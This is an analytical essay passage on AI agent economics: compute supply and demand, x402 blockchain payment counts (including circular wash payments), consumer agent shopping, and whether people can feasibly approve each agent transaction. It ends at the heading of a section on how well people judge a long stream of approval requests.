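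These totals are weaker evidence of growing demand than they appear, because they mix large models with small ones and many of Google's tokens come from short search summaries. A shortage depends on how fast demand for large models is growing at today's prices, which nobody has measured directly.

The level of demand is even less certain. Epoch AI estimated potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The top of the range is based on reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. If the roughly 14 million engineers worldwide who use AI daily each spent $300 every day, the total would exceed $1.5 trillion a year, which is hard to believe for 2026.

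The answer depends heavily on which of these estimates are right. With the highest estimate of demand and the longest requests, demand was already eight times what Nvidia's newest chips could supply. With the lowest estimate and the shortest requests, supply was a hundred times demand, and demand would take more than four years to catch up at the estimated growth rates. Neither rate is likely to hold that long.

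Supply has since turned out to be growing faster than 3.4-fold, at least for agents. Jason Li found, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the total agent-running capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while their peak calculating speed grew only 2.6-fold. Li measured this capacity with an index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed. The index models an agent with 262,000 tokens already in its cache that adds about 1,000 with each request (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, 2026). By this measure, a GB300 does eight times as much as an H200, an Nvidia chip from the previous generation.

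There are two reasons not to expect 4.6-fold growth every year. Nvidia's next platform should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of the whole stock. The index also measures potential output, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, GB300s reached only about half the modelled output. This shortfall affects the estimated total more than its growth.

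Demand has shown few signs of slowing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has been doubling roughly every month. These researchers are not typical customers, and their growth in use can't last, because a year of monthly doubling would be an increase of about 4,000-fold. But it suggests that people who can get more agent work at little cost to themselves will find uses for it. A shortage of computing power for large models in 2026 therefore seems more likely than not.

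By the end of 2027, there could instead be more computing for sale than customers will buy. Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing is sold to customers, and find that at current prices this share would still bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by then. Unless customers spend much more than that trend implies, some of the computing will go unsold.

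The estimate of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion depends heavily on current prices, as Duane McMullen, a reader, pointed out in a comment on the article. If the price of the same work kept falling by 47% a quarter until the end of 2027, the estimate would shrink to between $110 and $220 billion. Developers would also sell better models at higher prices, so the true figure would probably be well above that. A glut would make agents cheaper and a shortage would make them more expensive, but neither would matter much to a household whose grocery agent runs for ten minutes a week.

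## How much do agents buy and pay for, now and in the forecasts?

The household's grocery agent spends $90 a week at the shop and three cents on data. If someone in the house placed the order themselves from the agent's list, the agent would spend only the three cents, but the shop might still count the $90 as a sale that an agent influenced. Figures for "agent commerce" can refer to the number of payments, their value or the value of sales that agents influenced, and these are easy to confuse.

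The easiest payments to count are those that use x402, an open protocol that Coinbase launched in May 2025. It lets a program pay for something on the web as part of requesting it. The payments settle on public blockchains, where anyone can read them, whereas card companies keep their records private.

### How an x402 payment works

The name comes from a status code, "402 Payment Required", that the web's engineers set aside in the 1990s for a time when people would routinely pay for pages online. According to Visa, fixed card fees made payments of less than a dollar uneconomic, so the web came to run on advertising instead. An x402 payment puts the old code to use:

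1. The agent asks a server for something, such as today's rice prices.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the currencies it accepts and an address to pay.
3. The agent repeats its request and attaches a signed authorisation to move that sum out of its wallet.
4. A go-between, the facilitator, checks the authorisation, submits the transfer to the blockchain and usually pays the network's fee.
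5. The server sends the prices.

Galaxy Research points out that the facilitator never holds the money or the wallet's keys, so it can't spend more than the agent has signed for. Payments are nearly always in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. No person takes part in any of the five steps, although someone has to put money in the wallet first.

An AI model doesn't have to take part either. A short script that buys a weather forecast every hour would go through the same steps and leave the same record of two addresses, an amount and a time. The blockchain doesn't show why the payer wanted the forecast, whether the server sent it, or who controls the two addresses. A million payments from a person to themselves would therefore look at first like a million sales. In *Agentic payments*, the data provider Dune still labels every x402 payment as commerce between businesses and rates its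 confidence in the label as high.

### How much of the traffic is commerce

In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million x402 payments between May 2025 and September 2026. They were worth $52.7 million, or 26 cents each on average. The count covers every payment that a known facilitator handled on the blockchains Base (which Coinbase built), Solana and Polygon.

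Hodge then removed addresses that paid themselves, large flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. This removed about half the money, leaving $25.62 million that looked like commerce. To estimate how much of this came from agents, Hodge applied a loose test and a strict one. A payer passes the loose test if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. To pass the strict test, it must also have done this for months and either have paid more than one seller or appear in a public registry of agents. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money under the loose test and 0.6% under the strict one, or about $1.9 million and $150,000 over 16 months.

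The requirement that payments vary in size is debatable. The grocery agent always pays a cent per data request, so its data payments would fail even the loose test. Hodge acknowledges that the test may misclassify single-purpose agents as scripts. The registry is also weak evidence. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most registered identities are placeholders rather than working agents, and that the median agent on Base had received 70 cents in x402 payments. The true share could therefore lie outside Hodge's range, but it would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion much.

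Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, tested whether the money in 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026 ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They traced who had funded the wallets and where the recipients sent the money. They didn't try to identify which payers were agents. Real agents are automated, work at any hour and pay the same tiny price repeatedly, so the usual signs of a bot are little help in telling honest traffic from fake.

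Ling and colleagues could prove that 21% of the payments were fictitious, because a wallet had paid itself or the money had gone round a closed loop. Three wallets paid themselves a total of 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within the same two seconds. Another 64% of payments stayed within a group of linked wallets. One operator put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to the operator's address, which sent 98% of its receipts back to where the money had come from. The net cost was $6,917, or about a cent for every 45 payments. Ling and colleagues allow that such a loop might be a real business's internal bookkeeping, but the payments still shouldn't be counted as 31.6 million sales.

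Operators have a reason to do this, because public rankings sort services by the number of payments they complete, and some crypto projects use high payment counts to promote their own tokens. Facilitators also pay the network fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate came to only about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging for each payment, and the number of payments then had its largest lasting fall, although some big operators were winding down that month anyway. The number of paying wallets had already been falling, from 175,000 in October to under 15,000 in January, while payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832.

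Only 15% of the payments, worth $12.8 million, reached someone with no visible link to the payer. Ling and colleagues could trace $187,861 of that money to services in Coinbase's public catalogue of x402 sellers. The rest might have gone to private services, or to ordinary wallets that sell nothing. If all the money that isn't provably fictitious were real, the total would be $20.3 million, so the true value of independent trade lies between about $188,000 and $20.3 million. Hodge's strict estimate of $150,000 is close to the low end only by coincidence, because it measures money that came from likely agents rather than money that reached known sellers.

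Few of those sellers earn much. The catalogue listed 25,163 resources on Base in June 2026, but they shared 811 payment addresses, and only 249 of those had ever received $10 or more.

The timing of payments suggests that people prompt much of the real activity. Wallets that pay advertised services tend to be busier at certain hours of the day, whereas the fictitious payments continue at almost the same rate day and night. Agents can work at any hour, so the daily pattern probably comes from the people who give them work.

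### Why other counts differ

BTC-Echo's *USDC im Aufwind?* reports that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base in the 16 months to September 2026. More than 87% were for between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. Ling and colleagues found almost as many on the same blockchain, 136.7 million, in data that stop in June. Base carried millions of payments a month over the summer, so the two counts should be further apart if they used the same method. Chainalysis probably uses a shorter list of facilitators or a stricter rule for counting payments, though not one strict enough to remove most of the circular traffic.

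Chainalysis also sees signs of lasting use in wallet refills. According to *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, 89.3% of wallets first funded in the second quarter of 2026 received more money within 30 days, compared with 70.6% of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025. Refills are good evidence of lasting use only if the wallets belong to independent customers, because operators who circulate their own money refill wallets too. Ling and colleagues found that the wallets behind fictitious payments stayed active for a median of 220 days, compared with 16 days for the customers of advertised services.

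Visa reports a smaller total of $15.0 million over 109.6 million payments up to 21 April 2026, after removing known wash trading (sham trades with oneself) and test payments. The dollar total looks plausible beside the $12.8 million that Ling and colleagues could not link to the payer, but the number of payments does not. It is more than five times the 20.5 million payments behind that $12.8 million, and Visa's coverage of other blockchains is unlikely to explain all of the gap. Visa's filter seems to have removed most of the suspicious dollars but left in tens of millions of suspicious payments of a cent or less. Visa also describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent, but its totals give an average of 14 cents. Probably the typical payment is a fraction of a cent and a few large ones raise the average.

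The most surprising number, $2.59 billion across five blockchains in August 2026, comes from Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). Bitquery, another blockchain data company, counted every payment that used the same kind of signed authorisation as x402, whether or not a known x402 facilitator had submitted it. People use these authorisations for many other purposes, such as deposits at a trading venue. One contract that moves USDC between blockchains accounted for 88% of the total. Ling and colleagues had the same problem on Base, where they counted $44 million through known x402 facilitators but would have counted $772 million if they had accepted every authorisation of this type.

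| Source | What it covers | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | Three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Chainalysis, in BTC-Echo | Base, May 2025 to September 2026 | over 138 million | – | – |
| Visa | x402 to April 2026, without known wash trades and tests | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
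| Bitquery | All signed authorisations on five blockchains, August 2026 only | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | $142 |

Bitquery separates agents from people mainly by payment size, assuming that people move dollars and agents move a cent or less. By this rule, agents made 71% of August's payments, most of them in two loops. On Base, a single wallet had been paying a single address about three times a second since mid-July. On Polygon, a few hundred addresses sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. Bitquery puts the value of all agent payments on the two blockchains at about $57,000, but the Polygon loop alone comes to that much. At seven tenths of a cent per payment, the Base wallet would have spent about another $55,000 that month, so the total was probably at least $110,000.

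Without the two loops, 2.2 million agent payments a month remain, worth at most $22,000 if they average a cent or less. Hodge uses a very different method and finds that agents moved between $5,000 and $11,000 a month through x402 in 2026. The similar results are fairly good evidence that ordinary agent spending on x402 is tiny, though both methods would miss an agent that uses the protocol to buy something for $50.

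Solana is harder to judge because two counts of its payments disagree. Bitquery found more than 800,000 payments of a cent or less there on one day in August, and no seller received more than 5.4% of them, which looks like a real market. Ling and colleagues, who counted only payments through known facilitators, found that one recipient received 65% of Solana's payments and one source had funded 57% of the paying wallets. Bitquery's count also includes spam and other transfers unrelated to x402, so Ling and colleagues' narrower count is probably more reliable.

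### What people let agents buy

Blockchain data leave out most of the purchases an ordinary shopper would want an agent to make. Visa expects purchases such as flights and subscriptions, which it calls "macro commerce", to stay largely on cards, while software pays other software small amounts in cryptocurrency. Visa reports how many payments are made through x402 and a newer rival, but not how many purchases agents make on Visa cards.

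Some of the companies that would receive agents' orders report very few of them. In the week of Halloween 2026, people booked 320 million times through Uber and agents booked four times, according to TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*. The food delivery company DoorDash reported several hundred orders from agents, and Airbnb called its share negligible. Uber's finance chief explained the low number by saying that a person can book a ride in about 50 seconds.

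Those numbers may understate demand. An agent that uses a person's own browser and account could be mistaken for that person. The companies also have reasons to prefer that customers come to them directly. PYMNTS's *DoorDash Says Agentic Traffic Is Low, but AI Gains Are Not* (2026) reports that DoorDash has its own ordering agent, which fills a grocery basket in under two minutes. Some sellers block outside agents. Amazon, for example, blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse, shortly after its release, while promoting its own assistant, Alexa. In the week of Halloween, one of the main ways for agents to pay also did not exist yet.

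OpenAI launched that payment method, ChatGPT Wallet, on 13 November. It lets Dots, the company's personal agents, pay with a person's Visa, Mastercard or American Express card. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* describes how the agent finds a product and fills in the order, and the user then reviews the items and the total and approves the purchase with their face or a fingerprint. OpenAI plans to let people set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance, but at launch the user had to approve every purchase with a check of this kind.

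OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan in December. Infobae's *ChatGPT Plus sumó un asistente de IA que vigila facturas y precios* (2026) reports that every payment still needs the user's approval and that the wallet works only in the United States. In one of OpenAI's examples, a television's price falls by $300 a few weeks after someone buys it. The Dot detects the drop, checks the shop's policy and drafts a refund request, then waits for permission to send it. In this example, the agent could save the user money without making a purchase.

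OpenAI has more than 100 million paying subscribers across all its plans, so Dots could spread quickly. But Instant Checkout, its earlier attempt at shopping inside ChatGPT, struggled even though ChatGPT already had an enormous audience, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Muse, which has over 10 million users, may be a better sign of demand. Shopping has become one of its most popular uses, according to Perez's *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you*. But "AI-assisted shopping" includes asking which vacuum cleaner to get, so its popularity doesn't show how many purchases Muse completes.

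Surveys have the same weakness. In research by PYMNTS, a payments news outlet, 62% of American consumers expected to shop with agents at least occasionally within two years. The outlet's chief executive, Karen Webster, thinks this mostly means browsing. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), she compares letting an agent choose and pay to giving a valet your house and office keys along with your car key.

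China is the big exception. Alipay (2026) announced in February that its AI Pay service had handled more than 120 million transactions in a week, well over half the number Hodge counted on x402 in 16 months. Many were presumably orders for food and drink, which people can place by chatting with Alibaba's Qwen app. In May, Alipay (2026) reported 300 million transactions since the service launched in 2025. If the average transaction was only $2, the total would be $600 million, more than ten times the value of all the x402 payments Hodge counted, including the fake ones.

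The two announcements together also show that the February week was unusually busy. At most 180 million transactions took place in the rest of the period, so the weeks between February and late May averaged no more than about 12 million, a tenth of the peak. Growth may have resumed since. 李 (2026), in *支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单*, reports that purchase tasks for Alipay's agents rose sevenfold in the five months to September, but that figure is from the company and comes without a starting number.

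Agents probably had little independence in most of these transactions. Someone who tells an app to order a coffee has already decided to buy it, and the agent only carries out the order. *AI支付进入“ChatGPT时刻”？* (李, 2026) explains that even payments Alipay describes as automatic take place within limits the user has already approved. It also describes a September panel of four executives who were promoting agent payments. Only one of them, the head of Alipay's parent company, had used such payments, to buy some nuts and seaweed for a little over 40 yuan (about $6). That executive said 200 yuan was the most they would let an agent spend in a single payment next year.

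### Trillions of dollars, or quintillions of payments

McKinsey forecasts up to $5 trillion of commerce through agents by 2030. Galaxy Research gives $3 to $5 trillion and describes it as revenue from sales to consumers. McKinsey counts revenue that agents "orchestrate", which is broader than money they spend. The household's $90 order would plausibly count even if a person pressed the button to pay. Gartner predicts that by 2028 agents will be intermediaries in 90% of buying between businesses, with more than $15 trillion of spending going through them. An intermediary could be an agent that compares suppliers before a purchasing manager signs the contract, so this too is largely a forecast of agents' influence on purchases. The two totals cover different markets, and neither is directly comparable with the few million dollars of x402 commerce.

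Forecasts of value also imply few purchases per person. At $90 an order, $5 trillion is about 56 billion orders a year, or seven for every person alive. If each order needed a person's approval, the average person would get a request every seven or eight weeks. Business orders are usually larger, so the $15 trillion could involve even fewer purchases.

By contrast, Changpeng Zhao's forecast that agents will make a million times more payments than humans covers only the number of payments, and U.Today reports no date or monetary value for it. If people make 1.5 trillion cashless payments a year, or roughly one every two days per person, a million times as many would be 1.5 quintillion a year, or 48 billion every second. The true number of cashless payments people make could be double or half that assumed here without affecting the conclusion.

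| Who would make the payments | Payments per second for each |
|---|---|
| Gartner's 10 billion agents in 2030 | 5 |
| IDC's 2.2 billion active agents in 2030 | 21 |
| The 1.9 billion sessions that Epoch AI thinks the chips could run | 25 |

A session that writes 35 tokens a second would have time for only one or two tokens per payment, too few for a model to think about each one. Zhao's total would also require about 3,600 payments for every task in IDC's forecast for 2030. Each payment would have to be worth less than a hundredth of a cent, because at that size they would add up to $150 trillion a year, more than the output of the world economy. Network fees would exceed payments that small, since the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues studied cost about a quarter of a cent each to process.

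Zhao may have meant the forecast loosely, or may have meant that a typical agent will make a million times as many payments as a typical person. The second reading makes the forecast much less outlandish. Each agent would have to make about 500,000 payments a day, or six a second, and the busiest wallet in Bitquery's data on Base already makes about 250,000 a day. That wallet has only ever paid one address, so whoever set it up may have decided to buy only once.

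## Could people approve every transaction?

Many people who write about AI agents think that nobody could approve every transaction. They rely on four claims, usually two or three at a time:

- Agents will send more requests than people have time to answer.
- Agents act so fast that waiting for a person would cripple them.
- A person's time costs more than many of the payments are worth.
- People stop paying attention when the requests keep coming.

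Legal scholars' arguments against relying on human oversight mostly concern agents' speed and scale. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, writes that very capable agents will be costly to monitor, and that relying too heavily on human oversight is impractical and undermines the purpose of having agents. The same difficulty arises with human agents, whom the law sometimes requires to ask what an unclear instruction means. Kolt notes that each question reduces the benefit of delegating. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, apply the argument to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems while they run. They think the article naively assumes that a person can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse it. But Article 14 doesn't require human approval before every transaction, and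 many agents fall outside the high-risk category.

Tomašev and colleagues also argue that transactions would happen too fast for people to approve each one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument and traces it back to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that a machine might act so fast and so irrevocably that its user couldn't step in before it had finished.

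Writers on machine payments also argue that manual oversight costs too much. Xu's *The Agent Economy*, an academic paper that shares its title with Splunk's article, calls it "physically impossible" for millions of agents, and says that overseeing a payment of a fraction of a cent costs far more than the payment. *AESP* (2026), a proposed set of rules for agents' spending, makes the milder point that a person who has to approve every request to an outside service might as well not delegate.

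Company technologists tend to argue that there are too many transactions for people to approve each one. In *How to run a company*, Oreskovic (2026) quotes Zach Maybury, the technology chief of the betting company DraftKings: "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops."

Few of these writers want agents to run without human control. Kolt concludes that human oversight is inadequate on its own, and *AESP* would still refer any action its rules don't permit to a person.

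### How many reviewers would it take?

A short formula is enough to test the claim about volume:

reviewers needed = actions per day × escalation rate × seconds per review ÷ seconds a reviewer works per day

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) contains the same limit for patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI has made it much easier to submit work. The number of submissions multiplied by the time needed to review each one must not exceed the time reviewers have.

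IDC (2025) expects agents to perform 217 billion actions a day in 2029. Nobody knows how long a typical review would take, but as an illustration, suppose people must approve every action, and each reviewer spends ten seconds per action and works six hours a day. The world would need about 100 million reviewers working every day of the year. At $20 an hour, they would cost $4.4 trillion a year, about 65 times the $68 billion that IDC expects the computing to cost.

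But most actions aren't transactions. If 1% of them are, the number of reviewers needed falls to about 1 million and the cost to $44 billion a year, which is expensive but no longer absurd. The 1% is a guess. An agent that only edits files makes no transactions. Four of the grocery agent's 40 weekly actions are transactions, and if that 10% share were typical, 10 million reviewers would be needed.

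Agents make far fewer transactions today. Hodge's count of x402 payments comes to roughly 400,000 a day. Fewer than 200 people could approve them all at ten seconds each.

| What people would approve | Requests per day | Reviewers at 10 seconds each | Reviewers at 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action in IDC's forecast for 2029 | 217 billion | 100 million | 600 million |
| 1% of those actions | 2.2 billion | 1 million | 6 million |
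| Alipay's agent payments in its busy week of February 2026 | 17 million | 7,900 | 48,000 |
| All x402 payments | 400,000 | 185 | 1,100 |

Even 185 reviewers is probably too many, because Ling and colleagues showed that the number of x402 payments is a poor measure of real use. On Base, about 30 reviewers could have handled the payments that reached someone with no visible link to the payer.

Xu's claim about millions of agents is therefore too strong. A million agents as busy as IDC's would need about 100,000 reviewers if people approved every action, and about 1,000 if they approved only the 1% that are transactions. Maybury has a better case, because DraftKings already handles trillions of transactions, and even one trillion a year would take about 1.3 million reviewers. But people can't be approving those one by one today, so agents would not remove a safeguard the company has now.

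Growth is a bigger problem than the current volume. Naito proves that if the load on reviewers grows by a fixed percentage each year, while their capacity grows only by a fixed amount, the load will eventually exceed capacity. If capacity is otherwise constant, multiplying the number of reviewers by *k* delays this by ln *k* ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years, where *g* is the annual growth rate of the load. At 30% growth, doubling the reviewers delays it by only 2.6 years.

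Under IDC's projections, reviewers would fall behind much sooner. Its totals for 2025 and 2029 imply that the number of agent actions grows about 6.5-fold a year. At that rate, doubling the number of reviewers would delay the shortfall by four to five months, and asking people to approve only 1% of actions would delay it by about two and a half years. Growth that fast can't last, but while it did, a company that relied on hiring more reviewers would always be behind.

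### When people approve for their own agents

The obvious one to approve a purchase is the principal whose money the agent is spending, but the formula treats reviewers as a single pool responsible for everyone's purchases.

People would have far fewer requests to review if they approved only transactions. If 1% of the agent actions IDC projects are transactions, there would be about 2.2 billion to approve each day. Spread evenly among a little over eight billion people, that is about one request per person every four days. At ten seconds each, approving them would take the average person about 16 minutes a year. Users of ChatGPT Wallet already approve every purchase.

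Review capacity also grows with the load, because each person who gets an agent becomes a reviewer. In Naito's model, the load never overtakes capacity if capacity grows at a compound rate at least as high as the load's. Naito's argument is about institutions that must deal with whatever outsiders submit, but a household can give its agent less to do when the requests become a nuisance.

Requests won't spread evenly, though, and a few people may receive most of them. Jensen Huang imagines 100 agents for each Nvidia employee. If those agents were only as busy as IDC's, with about 217 actions a day each, the employee would have 21,700 actions a day to approve. Someone who did nothing else for eight hours would have 1.3 seconds for each.

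Approving only transactions would greatly reduce the workload. At 1%, the employee would get 217 requests a day, which would take 36 minutes at ten seconds each, or 3.6 hours at a minute each, nearly half the working day. The agents would also work around the clock, so about two thirds of the requests would arrive when the employee was off duty.

Companies are still far from this ratio. McKinsey has a little over six agents for every ten employees. If those agents were as active as the agents in IDC's forecast, the average employee would have about 136 actions, or one or two transactions, to approve each day.

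Agents could make the concentration worse without anyone deciding that they should. Blycha and colleagues point out that an agent can create copies of itself or sub-agents, each of which can send requests to the same responsible person. Someone who set up only one agent could then receive requests faster than they can review them.

### What a review costs

The average x402 payment in Hodge's count is about 26 cents. If someone who earns $20 an hour spends a minute reviewing a payment, the review costs 33 cents. Reviewing every payment this way would have cost about $66 million, more than the payments' total value of $52.7 million.

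Small changes in the assumptions reverse this result. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that checks the security of blockchain software, cites an estimate by the crypto firm Keyrock that 176 million agent payments totaled $73 million. At that average of 41 cents per payment, the review would cost less than the payment. A ten-second review, at under six cents, would cost less on either figure.

The average is also a poor guide to what people should review. Roy reports in *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* that Chainalysis found payments above $1 made up 95% of the value x402 moved on Base. More than 87% of payments are for ten cents or less, so if the Chainalysis finding still holds, a person who approved only payments above $1 would review nearly all the money but fewer than 13% of the payments.

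The cost argument is sound for tiny payments. One of Xu's examples is a tenth of a cent for a single answer from an AI model. If a reviewer earns $20 an hour, a ten-second review would cost more than 50 times as much as the answer, and only a review of less than a fifth of a second would cost no more than the answer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes the same mismatch in companies, where buying data normally means signing a contract, opening an account with the supplier and approving invoices. This doesn't justify letting agents spend freely, and *Agent-to-Agent Finance* calls it unacceptable to give an agent a company card without limits.

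Comparing the cost of a review with the price of the purchase is only a rough test, however. A review is worth having if it costs less than the average loss it prevents, which is the chance of a mistake times the share of mistakes the reviewer catches times the loss from each mistake. Suppose the grocery agent gets one order in a hundred so wrong that the household wastes the whole $90. The average loss is then 90 cents an order, so a one-minute review costing 33 cents is worth having if the reviewer catches more than about 37% of those mistakes. If the agent gets one order in a thousand that wrong, the average loss is nine cents, and the review would cost more than it saves even if the reviewer caught every mistake.

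Human review is easily worth its cost for large purchases. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' transactions, gives the example of a purchasing agent that reads a specification, decides that a $40,000 part qualifies and pays for it before anyone checks that judgment. Having an engineer check the specification for an hour, at $100, would add 0.25% to the cost. If the engineer catches every mistake and a wrong part is worthless, the check pays off as long as the agent picks the wrong part more than once in 400 purchases.

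Some mistakes would also have been easy for a reviewer to catch. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how a vending machine run by Anthropic's model Claude at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A person with no special training could have questioned the fish order at a glance.

A small payment can also have large consequences. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* discusses an agent that monitors the risk on a financial position, and notes that even a small payment may need evidence that it didn't influence a forbidden transaction. If an agent pays a cent for a price that is wrong and then makes a large trade because of it, it can lose far more than a cent on the trade. Reviewing the trades would usually make more sense than reviewing the data, since there are far fewer trades.

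People who approve their own agents' purchases are unpaid, but approval still takes time. If a person needs 50 seconds to book an Uber, approving an agent's booking in ten seconds would save 40 seconds, while studying it for a minute would save nothing. Kolt and *AESP* are right that approval can defeat the purpose of delegation, but this happens only when approving takes about as long as doing the job. A weekly grocery shop might take half an hour, so spending a minute checking the basket would still save most of that time. The three one-cent data requests are different, because nobody in the household would have made them without an agent.

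### How long the agent has to wait

Even a cheap review can be too slow. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* reports Chainalysis's view that x402 avoids human approvals that slow agents down. *AESP* aims to check an agent's payment against its owner's rules in under 200 milliseconds. A ten-second human review would take more than 50 times as long, and the agent would also have to wait for the reviewer to become free.

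*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, treats approval requests as a queue and gives a standard formula for the average wait:

average wait = *P* ÷ (*cμ* − *λ*)

Here *c* is the number of reviewers, *μ* is how many requests each can handle per second, *λ* is how many arrive per second, and *P* is the chance that a new request has to wait. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary. As arrivals approach the reviewers' total capacity, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the wait grows without limit.

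For one reviewer who takes ten seconds on average, the waits are:

| Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 seconds |
| 90% | 90 seconds |
| 99% | 16.5 minutes |

The earlier estimates of reviewers are therefore minimums, because they assume that everyone is busy all the time.

A large pool of reviewers needs little spare capacity to keep waits short. The 185 reviewers for x402 would put about 46 on duty at any moment. With 50 on duty, or 200 people in total, the average wait would be a second or two, as long as requests didn't come in bursts. A professional approval service could therefore answer most agents in well under a minute, day or night.

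But those 200 people wouldn't know which brand of rice the household likes, and the person who does know may be asleep. If someone sleeps for eight hours, answers immediately when awake and gets requests evenly through the day and night, the average wait is 80 minutes. Waits also add up when one step depends on another, as when the grocery agent needs its price data before it can fill the basket. If each of its four transactions waited half an hour for approval, a ten-minute job would take over two hours.

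Waiting for approval hardly matters for groceries, because the household can approve the order at breakfast. It matters more when someone else wants the same thing. Tomašev and colleagues describe two agents trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their owners. An agent that has to wake its owner may lose the room to one that doesn't. A rule requiring every buyer to approve purchases would remove much of this disadvantage, but no single buyer can impose one.

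Tomašev and colleagues expect competition to push agents to negotiate faster and faster, as it did with trading algorithms. People could still approve the resulting deals. Two agents could exchange a thousand offers in a second, agree on a price for a room, and then hold it for ten minutes while both their owners decide. This would not work for a trading algorithm, because its opportunity may disappear in a fraction of a second. A person could approve the algorithm's strategy or budget, but not its individual trades, no matter how many staff were available.

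### What if ten seconds isn't enough?

In ten seconds, a person can notice live fish in an order but can't tell whether a new supplier will still be reliable in two years. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the main limit on an economy full of agents will be people's capacity to verify what agents have done. In their model, automation gets cheaper as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while verification remains tied to human time and experience.

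The model gives the cost of verifying a task as:

cost to verify = *w* × *t* ÷ *S*

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is how long the outcome takes to reveal itself, and *S* is the expert's stock of experience. A compiler reports an error in code almost at once, but an investment may take years to turn out badly. Experience lowers the cost because a good expert can anticipate the outcome. It also raises the wage, and if experts' pay rises faster than their skill, verification becomes more expensive overall.

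A task is worth verifying only if checking it costs less than a budget that depends on the task's value. Catalini and colleagues think firms will often deploy agents even when the work isn't worth verifying, because the firm keeps the gains while other people bear part of the risk. They also expect the supply of experts to shrink as agents take over the junior jobs where people used to learn.

Because of this, the reviewer formula seems to underestimate the work of checking difficult purchases. If each of the 2.2 billion daily transactions needed an hour of expert attention instead of ten seconds, the number of reviewers needed would rise from 1 million to more than 360 million. Most purchases will need far less attention than that. Diya Jolly of the accounting software company Xero, who spoke at the same conference as Maybury, makes the sensible point that an agent can do a lot alone when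 the result is easy to test, but it is hard to remove the person when the decision involves judgment.

Catalini and colleagues' formula is less convincing as a measure of what approval costs. It multiplies the verifier's wage by the full time until the outcome is known, because the verifier remains responsible until then, but nobody spends two years reviewing one supply contract. People have always approved purchases without knowing how they would turn out. The model gives good reasons to expect bad approvals of complicated deals, but it doesn't show that people lack the time to approve them.

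Better tools could make careful checks faster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends software that searches and summarises agents' records, so reviewers don't have to read every step. This would help with the $40,000 part, where much of the work is finding out why the agent thought it qualified. It would not shorten the two years needed to learn whether the supplier was reliable.

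### Which parts of the argument hold

The claim that attention is limited is the most general of the four. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with two systems that guard the same coding agent. The system that asks a person about more actions produces the worse outcome, because its routine questions use up attention the person needed for the dangerous action. Every request takes some attention, whatever the size of the payment, although someone who gets one request every four days can easily spare it.

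The other claims hold only under narrower conditions. Agents would take too many actions for people to approve each one, but the number of transactions would be unmanageable only if a few people were responsible for very many agents, or if each review took much longer than ten seconds. Payments of a few cents would be too small to justify the cost of review. Approval would be too slow when an opportunity would disappear before a person could respond, which happens in some trading but rarely in shopping.

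A company could still require human approval for its larger purchases if it limits the number of requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that load, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Low-risk, reversible actions would go through automatically, while a person would still review irreversible actions, external actions and some other categories.

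Taken literally, this would require a person to approve each of the grocery agent's one-cent data requests, because the payments go to an outside company in cryptocurrency and the household can't get the money back. Exempting payments below a dollar would solve that problem, but the agent could then make 100,000 one-cent payments, totaling $1,000, without anyone approving them.

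## How well do people judge a long stream of approval requests?

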